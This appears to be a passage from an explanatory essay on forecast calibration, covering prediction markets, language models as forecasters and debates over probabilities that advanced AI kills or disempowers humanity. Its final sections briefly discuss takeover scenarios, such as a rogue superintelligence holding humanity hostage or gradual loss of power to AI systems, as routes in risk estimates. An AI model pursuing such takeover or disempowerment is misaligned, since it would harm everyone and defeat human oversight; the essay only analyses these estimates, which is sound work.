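Political prices were too moderate at almost every length of time before the outcome, and the pattern also appeared on Polymarket. A political contract priced at 70 cents a week before the outcome corresponded to a probability of about 83%. Weather prices were too extreme in the last hours before the outcome. Moving every price away from 50% would therefore improve the political forecasts but worsen the short-range weather ones.

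The timing suggests one reason for the moderation. A trader who is 99% sure of an outcome that will be known in a year can expect to earn about 4% by paying 95 cents for the contract. If a savings account pays as much, she has no reason to bid the price higher. Prices also depend on how much money each trader has and how much risk they are willing to take. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites the economist Charles Manski's finding that the same price can be consistent with different average beliefs among traders.

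Le left out prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents, but Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, studied the ends of the scale. They compared prices with payouts for Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026. When they pooled all purchases, contracts that cost 90 cents or more paid out 0.8 percentage points more often than their prices implied, and those that cost less than 10 cents paid out 0.2 points less often. The high-priced contracts were therefore slightly underpriced on average, so this record doesn't support distrusting a market price of 97% just because it is extreme.

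Small errors in probabilities near zero can be expensive even when they barely change the Brier score. People who bought the cheap contracts lost 19% of their money on average. Those contracts paid out about 1% of the time, which implies that buyers paid an average of about 1.2 cents for a contract worth about 1 cent.

The loss is also uncertain, because many of the half a billion trades are bets on the same few outcomes, and a few surprises can change the result. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 47% to a gain of 8%. Buyers lost 6% on average when each contract counted equally, but gained 4% when the researchers grouped related contracts, such as those on the candidates in one election, and gave each group equal weight. In politics and cryptocurrency, cheap contracts lost money whether the researchers pooled the purchases or counted contracts equally, but in sports they didn't.

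### Selected questions and incentives

The National Weather Service issues a rain forecast for every day, but most other forecasters have some choice about what to forecast. Mandel and Barnes started with 3,881 judgments in the Canadian reports and could score only 39% of them. Some of the rest explained events instead of predicting them, or depended on conditions that might never arise. Others used words such as "could" that were too vague to turn into a number, or described the event so loosely that nobody could agree whether it had happened.

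Those exclusions might have made the analysts look more accurate than they were, so Mandel and Barnes added some of the cases back. The Brier score rose from 0.074 to 0.090 when they included the forecasts with unclear outcomes and gave them partial credit, and to 0.097 when they instead included the vague forecasts and treated each as 50%. Both are still good scores, but no recalculation can include the questions that the analysts chose not to address. Prediction markets have a similar gap, since they list questions that people want to bet on and that can be settled clearly.

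Forecasters also respond to the consequences of being wrong. The Canadian analysts had to defend their work to sceptical managers and officials, which may explain why they were most cautious on the most important questions. Experts elsewhere may expect their superiors to reward bravado or vagueness more than candour. Published forecasts therefore reflect both what people believed and what they thought was safe to say.

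The press sometimes reports a forecast without its probability. In October 2005, when governments feared a bird flu pandemic, a survey asked public health experts for the chance that the virus would begin to spread efficiently between people within three years. Most said around 10%, while a group of technology experts gave higher figures. Issues in Science and Technology notes that the enormous press coverage left out the health experts' estimate, so readers had to guess it from how worried those experts sounded. When no pandemic came, anyone who had guessed 70% could accuse the health experts of exaggerating, although most of them had thought a pandemic unlikely and feared it because it could have killed so many people.

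## Language models as forecasters

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer hundreds of forecasting questions in a day, so a researcher can score more of a model's forecasts in a few months than presidential elections could provide in centuries. The early results were poor. In 2023 Philipp Schoenegger and Peter Park tested OpenAI's GPT-4 in a forecasting tournament and found that its forecasts were not significantly better than answering 50% to every question.

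Newer systems search the news before answering and easily beat a constant forecast of 50%. Some researchers find that models hedge and that extremizing improves their forecasts, while others find that models are overconfident. Much of this work uses ForecastBench, a continuing test with two kinds of question. Its market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Its dataset questions are about figures such as share prices and temperatures, and a program generates them from published data.

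### Hedging and the √3 correction

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that the investment firm Bridgewater built around OpenAI's o3 model. Ten copies of the model search the news independently, and each gives a probability. A supervisor model looks for disagreements among the ten and searches again to settle them. A formula then moves the resulting forecast away from 50%.

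The researchers added the formula because they think language models hedge. They say a model may answer 60% when the true probability is 85%, or 95% when the outcome is certain. They suspect the cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model to give the kinds of answer they prefer. Rewording the model's instructions did little to stop the hedging.

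They give two examples from July 2024, and neither is very convincing. In one, the model had to estimate the probability that an index of American corporate bonds would rise over the next month. It found that the index rises in about 61% of months, started from 62%, and went down to 60% after listing what could go wrong. The index did rise, but 60% is almost exactly the base rate. The formula would have raised the forecast to 67%, and nothing in the model's reasoning supports that increase.

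The other question was whether César Cielo would still hold the world record for 50 metres freestyle a month later. The record had stood for 14 years, and the model estimated that the chance of it surviving any one week was above 99%. It then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to "hedge" against a fast swim in Paris or a problem with the Wikipedia page that would settle the question. The record survived, but a few percentage points of doubt were reasonable because the Paris Olympics fell within that month.

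On 498 ForecastBench questions, the mean of the ten forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1140. Multiplying its log odds by √3, a factor based on Neyman and Roughgarden's work on averages, improved the score to 0.1076. The researchers fixed this factor in advance to avoid fitting it to the answers. A correction fitted to an older set of questions did less well, at 0.1104.

Alur and colleagues warn that the correction helps only when a forecast is already on the right side of 50%. It changes a 70% forecast to 81%, which cuts the Brier loss from 0.09 to 0.04 if the event happens but increases the loss from 0.49 to 0.66 if it doesn't. Over many forecasts of 70%, the correction improves the average score only if more than about 76% of the events happen.

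The improvement doesn't show that human feedback makes models hedge. When the researchers applied the same formula to the median forecasts of superforecasters, who had no such training, the best factor was 1.72, almost exactly √3. The best factor for the AIA system was 2.27, so it may have hedged more than the superforecasters did. But averages tend to be too moderate even when the individual forecasts are well calibrated, so some of the gain may come from undoing the effect of averaging.

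Leaked answers could also make extremizing look better than it is. The researchers ran the system after many of the events had happened, and a search engine set to exclude recent pages sometimes returns them. A model whose search results contain the answer should be very confident. The researchers estimated that 1.65% of search results leaked some information. When they replaced the forecast with 50% on every question that had at least five suspicious results, the Brier score without extremizing worsened by only 0.0007. Extremizing had improved that score by 0.0064, so leaks probably don't explain the gain.

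### One forecast or the average of ten

A year later, some of the same researchers found that the √3 correction made forecasts slightly worse. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1, equipped with a search tool, on 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. The correction raised the model's Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

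They also tried moving forecasts in the opposite direction with James-Stein shrinkage. This method pulls noisy estimates towards a common value, more strongly when the noise is large compared with the differences between the estimates. It lowered the score slightly, to 0.1503.

The common value was the mean forecast across a cluster of related questions, so that result isn't evidence for moving forecasts towards 50%. A cluster contained about seven questions on average, such as the original question, its opposite, rival outcomes, and stricter or looser versions of the same event. Suppose a model gives candidate A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of not winning, and gives her rivals B and C 25% and 15%. The mean is 35%, so shrinkage lowers the 40% forecast and moves it further from 50%. Shrinking every forecast towards zero did slightly better than shrinking towards the cluster mean,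 at 0.1498.

It would be easy to conclude that o3 hedged and GPT-5.1 doesn't, but the two tests corrected different things. Alur and colleagues extremized the mean of ten forecasts. Yuan and colleagues extremized a single forecast. (One passage calls it an ensemble mean, but the score of 0.1517 belongs to a single run, and the mean of ten runs scored 0.1417.)

A single forecast contains noise, and extremizing can magnify it. Suppose an event has an 80% chance, and a model forecasts 50% on one run and 90% on another. The correction leaves 50% unchanged and turns 90% into 98%, so the average squared error of the two forecasts, measured against 80%, rises from 0.05 to 0.06. Averaging the forecasts first gives 70%, which the correction raises to 81%, reducing the squared error from 0.01 to almost nothing.

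GPT-5.1's forecasts were also noisier than o3's. Averaging ten runs cut the Brier score by 0.010 for GPT-5.1 and 0.004 for o3. Each reduction roughly equals the variance among the runs, so GPT-5.1's forecasts typically differed from their mean by about 10 percentage points and o3's by about 6.

Noise may not be the whole explanation, because the models, search tools and questions also differed. GPT-5.1 was also warned in its instructions that the scoring would penalize overconfidence, but this should, if anything, have encouraged hedging and made extremizing more useful. Extremizing the mean of GPT-5.1's ten forecasts would be the obvious next test, but Yuan and colleagues don't report it.

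Some of GPT-5.1's errors were visible before any outcome was known. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but the totals were typically off by about 22 points. For complete sets of three or more rival outcomes, they were off by about 47 points. Averaging ten runs reduced these gaps to about 11 and 42 points, so noise explains much of the inconsistency between opposites but little of it among rival outcomes. Extremizing hardly reduced the 47-point gap.

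The researchers did better by training a small language model to read the forecasts in a cluster, along with the reasoning behind them, and revise each one, which lowered the Brier score to 0.1375. When they gave the model only the questions and numbers, the score was worse, at 0.1476. How far a forecast should move, and in which direction, evidently depended much more on the reasons for it than on how high or low it was.

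### Training on five scoring rules

Researchers can also train a model to forecast, with a scoring rule as the reward, instead of correcting its forecasts afterwards. Turtel and colleagues trained five versions of the open model GPT-OSS-120B on the same 7,076 questions about news events, using a different proper scoring rule for each version. The model made eight forecasts for each question. Training then made the forecasts that scored above their average score more likely, and the others less likely.

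The five rules reward improvements by different amounts. If an event happens, a forecast of 10% beats one of 5% by 0.69 under the log score, while 55% beats 50% by only 0.10. Under the Brier score, the margins are 0.09 and 0.05. When an event happens, training on the log score therefore penalizes a very low forecast much more heavily than training on the Brier score does.

The table shows the results on 965 new questions, with two constant forecasts for comparison. The last column gives the expected calibration error. The spherical score is another proper rule with limited penalties.

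| Rule used in training | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8), which stresses low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8), which stresses probabilities near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 |
| None (the original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Always 28.5% | 0.204 | 0 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.215 |

Only 28.5% of the events happened, so 50% was a poor neutral answer. Replacing it with the base rate improves the score by 0.046, and the best trained model improves it by a further 0.039. The 28.5% figure couldn't have been known in advance, but 27%, the rate among the training questions, would also have scored 0.204. Training made the models better calibrated. It also made them give low probabilities much more often than the original model did, which counts as bolder if caution means answering 50%.

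The Beta(8,8) scoring rule gives little weight to errors near 0% and 100%, and the model trained on it had more than twice the calibration error of the model trained on the log score.

Turtel and colleagues also split each model's improvement into bias, information and noise, using a method that Ville Satopää and others published in 2021. Bias is a general tendency to forecast too high or too low. Information is the variation in forecasts that correlates with the outcome. Noise is variation unrelated to the outcome, as when a model forecasts 40% on one run and 60% on the next from the same facts. Noise worsens both calibration and resolution, and Murphy's division of the Brier score doesn't isolate it. The newer method does, by assuming that a hidden, normally distributed quantity lies behind each event and each forecast, so its results are estimates that depend on this assumption.

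Models with similar Brier scores had improved in different ways. The model trained on the Brier score gained the most information but hardly reduced its noise. The one trained on the log score reduced its noise the most, and the one trained on Beta(2,8) gained the most from reducing bias. The models trained on the spherical and Beta(8,8) scores became noisier than the original model, which cancelled part of their improvement.

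Averaging several of a model's answers reduces noise but not bias, so a well-informed but noisy model is a good choice for a user who can run it ten times. A user who will act on a single answer may prefer a steadier model. The evidence that each scoring rule produces a particular kind of improvement is limited, because the main comparison used only one training run per rule. When the researchers repeated the training three times with the log and Brier scores, the small differences in accuracy changed from run to run, but the contrast between information and noise remained.

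### Overconfident models

The AIA system forecast badly when it couldn't search for news. In August 2025 Alur and colleagues ran it on prediction-market questions that were still open, so the answers couldn't have leaked. On the 64 questions that closed by 26 August, it had a Brier score of 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. A forecaster can do worse than 0.25 only by being confident and wrong on many questions. Without recent news, the system should have kept its forecasts close to the base rate, but it evidently didn't.

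Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on 300 questions from KalshiBench, a dataset drawn from Kalshi. The questions closed in October and November 2025. The models received each question, the rules for settling it and an instruction to be calibrated. When they expressed more than 90% confidence, they were wrong 15% to 32% of the time, depending on the model.

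The most dramatic result, a Brier score of 0.433 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, probably comes from a misunderstanding of the instructions, which asked for a "yes" or "no" and then for the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a probability below 50% only once. It was apparently stating its confidence in its own answer, so the scoring would have treated a confident "no" as a confident "yes". Three other models show the same pattern less strongly. GPT-5.2 still looks overconfident when its probabilities are read as confidence in its own answers, since they averaged 80% and it was right 65% of the time.

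Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 mostly followed the instructions. Its Brier score was 0.227, slightly better than the 0.240 it would have scored by always forecasting the base rate of 40%. These are some of its forecasts.

| Stated probability of "yes" | Number of forecasts | Average forecast | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 36 | 5% | 19% |
| 50–60% | 34 | 57% | 35% |
| Above 90% | 20 | 95% | 70% |

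Claude was overconfident at both ends of the scale, although the groups of forecasts are small. Its forecasts near the middle were wrong too. Moving a forecast of 57% towards the centre of the scale could have lowered it no further than 50%, but moving it towards the base rate would have brought it closer to 35%.

Nel suggests that training on human feedback makes models overconfident because raters prefer answers that sound confident. Alur and colleagues attribute models' hedging to the same training. Neither tested their explanation by comparing models before and after the training.

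*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) used quiz questions, not forecasts, to compare the original version of each of six open models with the version its developer had trained to follow instructions. The trained versions gave more correct answers, but their average calibration error was 13 percentage points higher. Putting the question in the usual chat format added almost 3 more points.

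The trained models were also more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own. The researchers showed each model a question with an answer, attributed to either the model or the user, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. When they asked for a percentage, the models rated answers attributed to themselves 18 points higher on average than identical answers attributed to the user. Attributing the answer to the user reduced calibration error by a similar amount, without retraining.

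This evidence fits Nel's explanation better, at least for questions of fact. But developers train models with more than human feedback, and that training could affect forecasts differently.

Models can remain overconfident even with access to news. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested several models with search tools on 126 Polymarket questions that all closed within days. In the table, a forecast of 10% counts as 90% confidence in "no".

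| Forecaster | Share of forecasts with over 80% confidence | How often those were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 42% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34% | 79% |
| Market prices | 45% | 95% |

The market's forecasts were highly confident slightly more often than either model's, so their better record came from more selective use of high confidence, not from caution.

Chai and colleagues then trained a version of Qwen3.6, called DeepForecaster, using another model's grades as the reward instead of outcomes. The grades covered its searches, its handling of evidence and its reasons for changing a probability. DeepForecaster was more than 90% confident on 26 questions, about as many as the original model, and was right on all of them. That is too few questions to show that it can be trusted at 99%, because a forecaster who is right 95% of the time would get all 26 right about one time in four. Its Brier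 score was 0.147, compared with 0.221 for the original model and 0.134 for the market.

### Have models caught up with superforecasters?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that, as of July 2026, it couldn't statistically distinguish the accuracy of several AI systems from that of superforecasters. Cassi AI had the top system, and xAI and Google DeepMind had others in this group. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI system had done before.

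Parity here means that the test found no clear difference. If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. A slightly better or slightly worse system could easily give the same result. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with a lead for AI.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. The two groups have also answered different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. The institute accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

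According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, the 2024 superforecasters also had to answer many questions in little time, working alone and unable to revise their forecasts as news arrived. Only about eight people answered each question. The company normally uses at least 16, and cites earlier research in which teams did better than individuals. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison, but these are real limitations, and a model that ties with superforecasters working alone might still do worse than a team of them.

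The AIA results compare the system with superforecasters on the same 498 questions, which the superforecasters had answered in 2024. The system's Brier score was 0.108 and the superforecasters' was 0.111, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Alur and colleagues had extremized only the system's forecasts, but it still scored better when they applied the correction that most improved the superforecasters' score. However, the system made its forecasts after many of the outcomes were known, so there was a small risk that some had leaked to it, and the superforecasters had again worked alone.

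Another objection is that a model can score well on market questions by copying the market price. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its instructions, and it repeated the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. The AIA system did more than copy, because on 76 market questions it had a Brier score of 0.085 without the prices and 0.075 with them, compared with 0.096 for the prices alone and 0.074 for the superforecasters.

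On a harder set of 1,610 questions from busy markets, the market did better than the AIA system, scoring 0.111 against 0.126. But a weighted average of the two, with about two thirds of the weight on the market, did better than either, at 0.106. The system's forecasts therefore contained some information that the market price lacked.

Good Judgment also complains that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, need little judgment about new situations. Across all market questions, superforecasters had a clear lead as recently as April 2026, with a Brier score of about 0.039 against 0.059 for the best AI system. By July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters.

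Good Judgment cites the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decision of September 2025 as an example of better human judgment. Superforecasters kept their forecast of a rate cut at 100%, while the market stayed in the low 90s and an AI system tested by the *Financial Times* dipped below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, but this is weak evidence of who judged better, because a cut was only 1.1 times as likely under a forecast of 100% as under one of 90%. Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on the Fed's decisions. A record over many meetings would be much stronger evidence, provided that it included every 100% forecast that turned out wrong.

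## Disputes over AI risk, where few forecasts can yet be scored

Forecasters find out within weeks whether the Federal Reserve has cut interest rates. People who estimate the chance that advanced AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity have no outcomes to learn from, and if either happens, there may be nobody left to score the forecasts. Their estimates range from one in five million to near certainty, and critics have accused people at both ends of overconfidence.

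### The published probabilities

In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, counting fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, with no deadline. Most other well-known estimates come from individual writers. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave one in a 2021 report on AI systems that seek power, and in a later essay he cites a much lower one from another philosopher, David Thorstad.

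| Who | Year | Event | Probability | Log odds, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | by 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 0.00002% | −22 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | −8 |
| Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger | 2025 | Misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone | 2.6% | −5.2 |
| AI specialists in the same tournament (median) | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | −5 |
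| AI researchers (median) | 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% | −4.2 |
| Joe Carlsmith | 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 5% | −4.2 |
| Toby Ord, a philosopher | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within 100 years | 10% | −3.2 |
| Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist | by 2025 | AI catastrophe | 99.9999% | +20 |

Some of these people disagree less than they appear to in the table, because they were estimating the probability of different outcomes by different deadlines. An existential catastrophe includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future, so it is more likely than extinction.

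Even small changes of wording can affect forecasts. In a second question, AI Impacts asked another randomly chosen group of researchers how likely the same outcomes were to result from humans' inability to control advanced AI. The median answer was 10%, twice the answer to the first question. But losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together.

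Almost every estimate in the table is extreme. A credence of 2% is as far from the middle of the scale as one of 98%, and reaching either from 50% requires 5.6 bits of evidence. People often hear 2% as cautious and 98% as wild, perhaps because most predicted disasters don't happen. That base rate is an argument for a low credence and should be judged on its merits, but it doesn't make 2% moderate.

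### An estimate in five stages

Bentham's Bulldog published his estimate in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI built with present methods will kill everyone. The blogger thinks they are far too confident. He lists five things that must all happen before misaligned AI could destroy or disempower humanity, and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

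| Stage | Probability |
|---|---|
| People build superintelligent AI agents | 90% |
| Ordinary training fails to align them with human interests | 30% |
| More sophisticated methods fail too | 30% |
| No alarming near miss leads people to shut AI down | 40% |
| The AI is capable of killing or disempowering everyone | 80% |

Multiplying the five gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026, or 2.6%. All five of his numbers are between 30% and 90%, but their product is more than five bits from 50% in log odds. The product is also sensitive to small changes in the numbers. Someone who used 50%, 50% and 60% for the three middle stages would get 11%, and someone who used 90%, 70%, 70%, 80% and 90% for all five would get 32%.

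He calls it insane that the risk is as high as 2.6% and wants the world to do much more about it. He also sees about an 8% chance that AI will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, such as through deliberate misuse. His total for all AI catastrophes is therefore about 10%, so a reader who remembers only the 2.6% will think his estimate is about a quarter of what it is.

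### The multiple stage fallacy

Yudkowsky had criticized this kind of estimate years earlier in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. He used the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican candidate for president, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages. At 50% each, the remaining two would have left him with a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets gave him 74%, and he later won it.

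Yudkowsky thinks such estimates tend to go wrong in three ways. People fail to adjust the probabilities of later stages for what they would have learned if the earlier ones had happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also choose middling probabilities for each stage, so listing enough stages can make almost any event look unlikely.

Even someone who knows about the first error can easily make it. Suppose there is a 25% chance that aligning a superintelligence is hard, in which case any given approach fails 90% of the time. Otherwise it is easy, and any given approach fails 10% of the time. Before anyone has tried, each approach has a 30% chance of failing. But if the first one fails, the problem is probably hard, and the chance that the second will also fail rises to 70%. Using 70% instead of 30% at the third stage would raise the blogger's total from 2.6% to 6%.

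Trump's success shows the same thing. A candidate who has won four stages at even odds each is probably stronger than he looked at the start. Yudkowsky adds that people adjust much less when they imagine such a surprise than when they see it happen.

The third error matters most here, because it turns caution into overconfidence. The table shows the product for various numbers of stages.

| Number of stages | 90% at each | 80% at each | 50% at each |
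|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 33% | 3% |
| 10 | 35% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 12% | 1% | 0.0001% |

Someone who has read about overconfidence may hesitate to put any stage above 80%. But if she gives each of 20 stages an 80% chance, she must be about 99% confident that the event won't happen. If each stage had a 98% chance, the event would have a 67% chance of happening.

Yudkowsky called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance of success for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman defends his method of multiplying the probabilities of successive stages. He points out that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier stages, as Yudkowsky recommends. He had also considered other routes, but thought the main alternative, thawing and reviving the body, had less than a 0.1% chance. He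 accepts that imagining a long run of successes is hard, and that his first version gave too much weight to failure for "other" reasons. But businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the shares of customers who pass each step towards a purchase, and he says this works much better than guessing the total. He also notes that Yudkowsky gave only two examples of the method failing.

Kaufman is right that two examples don't show that the method usually fails. A former Good Judgment Project participant who discussed Yudkowsky's post recalled that the project's best forecasters broke questions into stages all the time. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, so a critic has to identify a particular wrong number or an omitted route to the outcome.

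Bentham's Bulldog knew of the fallacy and had answered the charge in his review. He wrote that he was assuming at each stage that the earlier ones had happened, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting how many claims an argument depends on. But in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Max Harms, who works on AI alignment, says he thinks the blogger made all three errors. To support the charge of the second error, he lists routes to disaster that the five stages omit. For example, most superintelligent AIs might be aligned while a single rogue one held humanity hostage with a weapon, or people might gradually lose power to AI systems without any system staging a takeover.

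For the third, Harms points to the blogger's remark that the "outside view" of each step, an estimate from similar cases, leaves considerable uncertainty. No similar cases exist for a world in which two kinds of alignment have already failed, so a person who takes an outside view of that stage will tend to choose a number near the middle simply because she doesn't know. Combining several such numbers produces a confident forecast of survival, even though she chose each one out of ignorance.

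Harms also calls the blogger more confident than the average expert. A reader of *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* objected that the median expert in a large survey said 5%, quite close to the blogger's 2.6%, and that expert forecasters put the risk below 1%. The reader has a point about the survey, since 2.6% and 5% differ by one bit.

### The same method in reverse

A list of stages can also make survival look unlikely. Harms imagines someone who reasons that to survive the next hundred years, humanity must survive 2026, then 2027, and so on. Knowing little about a year like 2093, she might give each year a 99% chance of survival, which seems confident. But the chance of surviving all hundred years would then be 0.99^100, or 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of doom. To get a 2.6% chance of doom instead, she would have to give each year about a 99.97% chance of survival.

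A shorter list has the same effect. Survival might require that nobody builds a misaligned superintelligence, nobody uses an aligned one for mass murder, countries don't fight a catastrophic war over AI, people don't gradually hand over all power to AI, and no unforeseen disaster occurs. If each condition has an 80% chance of being met, the chance of survival is 33%. This list treats survival, rather than catastrophe as in the blogger's list, as the outcome that requires every condition to hold.

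Both lists can be logically correct because they describe the same futures. If a person's answers from the two lists don't add up to 100%, at least one of her numbers is wrong, and working through both is a good way to find the error. Someone who gets 2.6% for catastrophe from one list and 33% for survival from the other has left 64% of her credence unaccounted for.

### Does ignorance imply 50/50?

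Some people avoid lists and argue that, because nobody can know what a superintelligent AI would do, the chance that humanity survives it is 50%. They say that anyone who gives another figure is claiming knowledge that nobody has.

This argument also uses the principle of indifference, so its answer still depends on how the possibilities are listed. A critic suggested starting from the number of survivors instead. If every number from zero to 10 billion is equally likely, the chance of fewer than 5,000 survivors is one in two million. If each person separately has a 50% chance of living, about half of humanity would survive, and the chance that everyone would die starts with more than two billion zeros after the decimal point. The critic didn't believe either calculation, but both appeal to ignorance in the same way as the original argument, and they make extinction almost impossible.

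The 50/50 answer also causes problems when the question includes a date. A person who gives 50% to extinction by 2050 and 50% to extinction by 2100, because she doesn't know about either, implies that there is no risk in the second half of the century. If she is only 60% sure that anyone will build a superintelligence by 2100, and gives humanity a 50% chance of surviving one, the risk by that date is 30%, not 50%.

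We do not know what a superintelligence would do, which is a good reason to distrust a probability like 99.9999%, since nobody could defend it without detailed knowledge. But that ignorance is compatible with many probabilities other than 50%.

### Moderates and radicals

In August 2025 a dispute began over whether moderation helps people think well about AI risk. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, Buck Shlegeris divides people who worry about the risk into radicals, who campaign for costly restrictions on AI, and moderates like himself, who look for cheap safety measures that AI companies might adopt. Moderates mostly try to persuade well-informed company staff, who notice bluffing and can attack the weak parts of an argument. Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who know less about AI and respond to confidence and slogans. Shlegeris therefore thinks working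 as a moderate is better for a person's judgment. He grants that moderates may become too friendly to AI companies, and says the advantage isn't a strong reason to think their strategy is right.

Yudkowsky replied that moderates "are selected to believe nice-sounding moderate things", and that reality does not depend on which beliefs fit in. He gave two examples of beliefs that had sounded reasonable to people around Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. One was a forecast with a median date of 2050 for human-level AI. The other was Carlsmith's 5%, which, Yudkowsky said, involved only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build AI agents. He also criticized deliberate extremists, and objected to Yampolskiy's 99.9999%.

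One reader pointed out that Yudkowsky had misdescribed Carlsmith's report, and Yudkowsky accepted the correction. The 80% was Carlsmith's probability of strong incentives to build systems that outperform the best humans at powerful tasks, make plans and understand how they could gain power over people. The reader still agreed that the report suffered from the multiple stage fallacy, because an AI could take over even without those incentives.

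Carlsmith multiplied 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95% to get 5.1%. The disputed 80% hardly affects the result, since replacing it with certainty would raise the total only to 6.4%. If 5% was far too low, the main error must be in the other numbers, most likely the four between 40% and 65%.

The 2050 forecast came from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra used comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need. A commenter with some inside knowledge wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that the organization's outlook around 2020 amounted to a median of about 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin. In a 2026 episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, Scott Alexander concludes that a date around the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". But the written version, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, also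 credits Cotra with seeing that progress would come mainly from computing power, which many people doubted at the time.

A median can make a forecast look more precise than it was. One participant in the exchange noted that Cotra had given a 25% chance to human-level AI by 2040. If Yudkowsky's median was about 2040, as another participant inferred from what he wrote in 2021, he gave the same event a 50% chance. Its occurrence would then be only twice as likely under his forecast as under hers. That would be one bit of evidence in his favour, which is weak support for calling her figure nuts.

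Another reader objected that Yudkowsky was relying on hindsight. People who predicted fast progress deserve credit for the prediction, but no extra credit for saying afterwards that it was obvious. They would say that even if the question had been hard and they had guessed right, so they would have needed to show it was obvious before the outcome was known.

Yudkowsky's defenders compared the case to a published proof that mathematicians accept until someone finds a counterexample. When the mathematicians go back and find the faulty step, they learn something about how they missed it. This fairly describes how people learn from mistakes. But a mathematician can point to the faulty step, whereas nobody in the exchange showed that Cotra or Carlsmith had chosen their numbers because they sounded moderate, and two examples picked after the fact can't establish that.

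The exchange also mixed up two kinds of moderation, which one reader distinguished as believing only moderate things and adopting moderate strategies. Shlegeris was defending moderate strategies, while Yudkowsky was attacking moderate beliefs. Someone who is 90% sure of disaster might still work on cheap safety measures because she thinks companies will accept nothing else, and someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% might campaign for a worldwide ban because she considers that risk intolerable. A better objection to Shlegeris's argument was that moderates may reason well mainly because they have chosen easier questions.

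### Yudkowsky's early predictions

Yudkowsky also has a forecasting record. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel argued that people shouldn't give special weight to Yudkowsky's view that misaligned AI is virtually certain to kill everyone. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and would probably lead to extinction. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI of more than human ability, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he described a small group of programmers in a basement who would make a breakthrough with little computing power and produce an AI that could rewrite itself. He thought economic output could plausibly grow by a factor of 10^20 in not much more than a week.

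Garfinkel says that he picked out bad predictions and that Yudkowsky's record would look better in a full survey. Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he made the first of these predictions. Some of Garfinkel's critics added that people who break new ground will always have a mixed record, and that someone can avoid visible failures by never saying anything bold. They also credited Yudkowsky with taking AI risk seriously long before most experts did.

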